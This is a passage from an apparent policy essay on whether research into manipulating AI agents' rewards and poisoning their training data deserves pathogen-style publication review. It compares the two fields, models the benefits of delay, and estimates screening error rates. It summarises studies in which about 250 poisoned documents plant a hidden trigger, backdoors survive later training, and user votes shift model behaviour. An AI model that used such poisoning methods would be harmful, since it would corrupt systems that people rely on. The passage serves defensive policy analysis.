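Flaw disclosure provides the clearest rule, but only because the tool paper names a company. If the researchers rewrote the program to work on any chatbot that learns from user feedback and removed the company's name, the program would be more dangerous, but they would no longer have one obvious developer to warn. Partnership on AI's separate review would handle this version better because it depends on the possible harm, not on who owns the target.

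Like existing conference reviews, the proposed review would start only when authors submit a paper, so it could not stop the spread of a program they had already posted online. An ethics committee or an employer could act sooner, but only if it oversaw the authors and checked for dual-use risks.

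## Where reward manipulation resembles pathogen research and where it does not

Officials designed most dual-use controls for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Those controls suit research on reward manipulation only to the extent that its risks are similar.

| Point of comparison | Making a pathogen more dangerous | Manipulating an agent's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | A pandemic that nobody can call back | Whatever damage the agent does before its owner stops it |
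| What a reader can do with the paper alone | Little without laboratory skill | A lot, if the authors release code and the reader can program |
| Access the attacker still needs | A pathogen or the means to make one, and a laboratory | Control of rewards, training data, user feedback or payments |
| Physical or funding chokepoint | Grants, registration of pathogens, laboratory inspections | Almost none outside the system under attack |
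| Repair after disclosure | Slow, and sometimes impossible | Quick for an unguarded channel, slow for a model that has already learned the behaviour |
| What defenders gain from publication | Disputed | Useful tests, but few complete defences |
| Harmless uses | Some vaccine and surveillance research | Most training of AI agents, and much ordinary pricing and regulation |

### A smaller harm, but a shorter way to it

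The clearest difference is the size of the worst possible harm. A pandemic virus such as the 1918 influenza copies itself and can kill tens of millions of people. A corrupted reward changes one agent, or one model and the products built on it, and the owner can usually switch them off. Switching them off does not recover money the agent has already lost, and a developer who has published a model's parameters cannot recall other people's copies. Still, the evidence on reward poisoning comes from experiments, none of which points to harm on the scale of a pandemic.

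Severity can outweigh a low chance of misuse. Suppose publishing a virus paper adds one chance in 100,000 of an outbreak that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 lives, even though the paper will almost certainly not cause an outbreak. A paper on reward poisoning would do as much expected harm only if it made a serious disaster fairly likely.

Most readers of a paper about a virus, however, would still be far from able to make the virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience the use of an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could search the web, and the other could also use language models from three leading companies, with the safety filters off.

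Only 5 of the 76 people in the web group (6.6%) completed the core steps, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the group with language models. The models seemed to help people get further through the intermediate steps. They date from mid-2025 and are far behind today's, so the small difference between the groups is weak evidence about current AI. The web group's high failure rate is more relevant here, because those people had plenty of public instructions and still lacked the hands-on skill. Trained virologists would not face the same barrier, and they are the people a bird flu paper's methods section would help most.

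Unlike pathogen research, reward manipulation research does not require a laboratory. Someone who can program can run published attack code on an ordinary computer, and coding agents make it easier to recreate withheld code. An exemption for purely computational work, like the one in US biology policy, would therefore cover all research on reward manipulation.

Governments also have fewer ways to control research on reward manipulation. They can refuse a grant for virus research and inspect the laboratory, but a small simulation of a poisoned agent needs neither a grant nor a licence. Export controls are the closest equivalent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, and a 2021 European Union regulation both cover intrusion software. Such rules might apply to a program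 that breaks into a company's database to change its preference data, but almost certainly not to a theorem about the smallest change to a reward function.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the security effect of publication varies by field, and that AI researchers have borrowed their views on it too readily from computer security. The effect depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

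The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe them as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who could not afford the computing to train one.

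Disclosing a software flaw is usually the better choice because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. The case for disclosure is weaker for locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. The case is weaker still in nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. For viruses, it depends largely on whether scientists can develop a vaccine or treatment in reasonable time.

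Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI research closer to the lock example, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of open science, so their argument is not a complete case for secrecy.

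Researchers who released text generators after GPT-2 had already argued for release. Grover's developers at the University of Washington, whose model wrote fake news, argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that some attackers are less capable than others. A government may be able to build its own model when a small-time fraudster cannot.

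They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons that way, every result gets published, so researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is a good test for a conference setting its policy, but it is less convincing for a single team when withholding its result would change nothing, unless other teams are likely to follow its example.

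Reward manipulation partly resembles both software flaws and lock flaws. The weakness is usually in a technical channel, and a company can stop training on unchecked feedback today, much as it would patch a program. Once a model has learned from corrupted data, however, the sure remedy is to replace it, as a landlord would replace locks whose master-key system is insecure.

Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Someone with a detector for machine-written news can discard every article it catches and publish the rest, and the Grover team found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. A filter for preference data would let an attacker test false comparisons in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that well-meant defensive AI research may add to the risks. It cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity.

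### Later work on delay and defence

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses part of the earlier argument mathematically. The paper is about releasing trained AI models, but its reasoning also applies to attack methods. Withholding delays only people who can't get something similar another way. If a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

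In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers acquire the capability without release at a rate of 0.95 per year, and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of secrecy, 39% of those attackers would still lack it, compared with 50% of the defenders, so release would help the defenders more. But casual attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open release with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The rates are illustrative, so the model cannot be used to determine what anyone should publish, but it shows what a reviewer would need to estimate.

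The model also shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose that selected developers hear about an attack $\tau$ (tau) years before publication and put a fix in place at a rate of $\mu$ (mu) per year. The chance that a given developer finishes before both the attackers' own discovery and the publication date is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

If a developer has six months' warning and attackers discover the method at a rate of 0.95 per year, a fix that takes six months on average has a 52% chance of arriving in time. If the developer has to retrain a model and that takes two years on average, the chance falls to 18%. These repair times are assumed, but the difference between them explains why advance warning, which works for software, may do little for corrupted models.

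Publication helps defenders only if someone uses the knowledge to build a defence. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defence. Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers. AI venues were almost balanced, and NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more papers on defence. The counts cover only papers that the reviews cited, so they are only a rough guide to the whole field.

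Zhang blames the imbalance partly on unequal standards. An attack needs to work only once, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the system worse. Putting a defence into a product also takes engineering that universities seldom do, and companies may keep their own protections private. Zhang does not want fewer attack papers, and accepts that researchers may need to identify the threats in a new area first. That justification is less persuasive where the threats are already well known.

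At least one group has used a published attack to build a defence against reward poisoning. Other researchers may leave that work to someone else. In Happe and Cito's survey of AI hacking agents, 48% of the papers that acknowledged possible misuse reported no countermeasures, not even general advice.

Researchers can sometimes give defenders most of the benefit of a study without publishing the full method. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI agents on software flaws that were not yet public. The researchers told the affected parties privately and published anonymised results, but withheld the targets, the instructions for exploiting the flaws and the patches. The drawback is that outsiders cannot fully repeat the experiments. Researchers who study poisoned preference data could take the same approach.

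### Why stricter review might be justified

Older research on reward poisoning mostly concerned agents in small simulated worlds. Agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some handle money. If an agent that pays a company's invoices has learned to favour one supplier, it may make hundreds of bad payments before anyone checks. The same attack therefore does more harm as owners trust their agents with more.

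Many products also depend on the same few models, and the companies that train those models share suppliers. One supplier, Mercor, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to provide human judgement for training AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The intruders got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI incident database entry, puts the number of affected firms in the thousands. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began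 investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

These accounts describe exposed information, not altered training data. But an intruder who can read a supplier's files may sometimes be able to change them. One change at a shared supplier could reach several leading models, giving it some of the reach that a virus gets by spreading.

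An attacker may not need to change much training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger that disrupted a model's output, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on far more clean text than the smallest, and the documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. An attack with 100 documents failed. The experiments corrupted ordinary training text instead of rewards, and even the largest model was small by current standards. Still, the result undermines the hope that a bigger dataset will dilute an attack until it is harmless.

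A manipulated model may also be hard to repair. Sanderson and colleagues found that later training can hide a backdoor without removing it, so a developer may wrongly believe the problem is solved while products continue to run on the compromised model. If reviewers could hold back a working method until the main developers had closed the channel it uses, they might prevent harm that would be hard to undo.

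This is a good argument for reviewing a tool that an outsider could use against a widely used model, but it does not apply to most theoretical work. Delaying publication is useful only if the people who receive the warning can act on it. Publication review also would not have helped prevent the breach at Mercor, where the intruders exploited the software supply chain and did not need a paper on reward poisoning.

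### Securing the rewards instead of the papers

An attacker who has read the research still cannot use these methods without influence over an agent's rewards, training data or payments. Controlling who has that influence also protects against unpublished methods and methods published in countries that do not review such papers. Biology combines rules on research with similar controls, such as the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain pathogens.

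Many of the published attacks assume so much access that the attacker could do serious damage without the paper, so restricting access would achieve more than withholding the mathematics. Examples include the attacks on rewards that Banihashem and colleagues defend against, and the label reversals in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, where even deciding whether any set of reversals would work is NP-hard in general.

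The appropriate control depends on how the attacker gets in.

| Way in | What the owner could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function or simulator | Limit who can edit it, and compare it regularly with a protected copy | An insider may have permission, or a bought-in simulator may arrive corrupted |
| Preference data from hired raters | Check identities, limit each rater's share and have several people judge the same answers | Some attacks use labels that an honest rater would also choose |
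| Votes from users | Limit the votes that count from each account, or keep them out of training | An attacker may control many accounts |
| Payments to a working agent | Restrict the offers that the agent may accept | Other firms' agents may still take the money |

User votes are the hardest test for this approach, because casting them may require only an account. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user's prompts and votes could shift what small language models learned. The effect on multiple-choice answers persisted when honest examples outnumbered hostile ones by 100 to 1. It was usually much weaker when the models wrote free-form answers about invented facts or false news, although they picked up an insecure programming habit. Hillel and colleagues used open models, without whatever protections commercial developers add, and contacted the major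 providers.

That attack could be a reason for secrecy, since many people meet its requirements. It is also a reason to publish, because developers need to know that they cannot safely assume honest users' votes will outweigh a hostile user's. Defending against the attack does not require secrecy. Suppose an attack needs 250 hostile votes and a developer counts at most five from each verified account in a round of training. The attacker then needs 50 verified accounts instead of one, and the developer can look for accounts that vote together.

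Access control does not stop an owner from teaching her own agent to cheat customers, and it depends on each supplier being as careful as the developer. A small firm may not have the staff to check its feedback. Publication review would not solve these problems, although it would occasionally give a firm more time. For most research on reward manipulation, the evidence favours securing the feedback channels first and reserving review for methods that use a publicly open channel that developers cannot quickly close.

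### How many harmless papers a screen would catch

Harmless uses of reward manipulation are so common that most of the papers flagged by even an accurate screen would be harmless. Nobody has measured the real figures, so this example uses assumed ones. A group of conferences receives 20,000 papers, of which 20 are dangerous. Its screen catches 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would therefore flag 16 dangerous papers and about 400 harmless ones.

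The screen flags 16 of the 20 dangerous papers and about 400 of the 19,980 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the 416 papers reviewers receive are dangerous. The share is this low because there are so many harmless papers that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces 25 false alarms for every dangerous paper caught.

A narrower trigger might cover only papers that include a working attack that targets a system in use and requires no special access. It would leave out most theory, ordinary work on reward design and studies of simulated agents. It would also miss dangerous ideas published without code. Another option is to keep the broad trigger but have someone spend half an hour reviewing each flagged paper before calling in experts. The table adds assumed error rates for these alternatives.

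| Screen | Dangerous papers caught | Dangerous papers missed | Harmless papers sent to experts | Share of the experts' papers that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 16 | 4 | 400 | 4% |
| Broad, then a short check that clears 90% of the harmless papers and one dangerous one | 15 | 5 | 40 | 27% |
| Narrow: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 38% |
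| Very narrow: catches 20%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 4 | 16 | 2 | 67% |

At 50 hours a paper, the middle of Vishwarupe and colleagues' estimate for confidential review, the broad screen would take 20,800 hours, about as much as 12 people work in a year, and the narrow screen would take 1,600. The short check would take 208 hours and leave the experts with 2,750 hours of review. It finds three more of the dangerous papers than the narrow screen does, so it may be worth the extra time if a missed paper could do serious harm.

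The very narrow screen misses 16 of the 20 dangerous papers, although it has the best result in the last column. US review of pathogen research before funding also had a narrow trigger. ASPR's *Research Reviews* counts four projects, but readers cannot tell from that count how many dangerous projects the review missed.

Checking for missed papers is hard. A conference using the broad screen could have specialists read 500 of the 19,584 papers the screen did not flag. If four of those 19,584 papers were dangerous, there would be about a 90% chance that the sample contained none of them.
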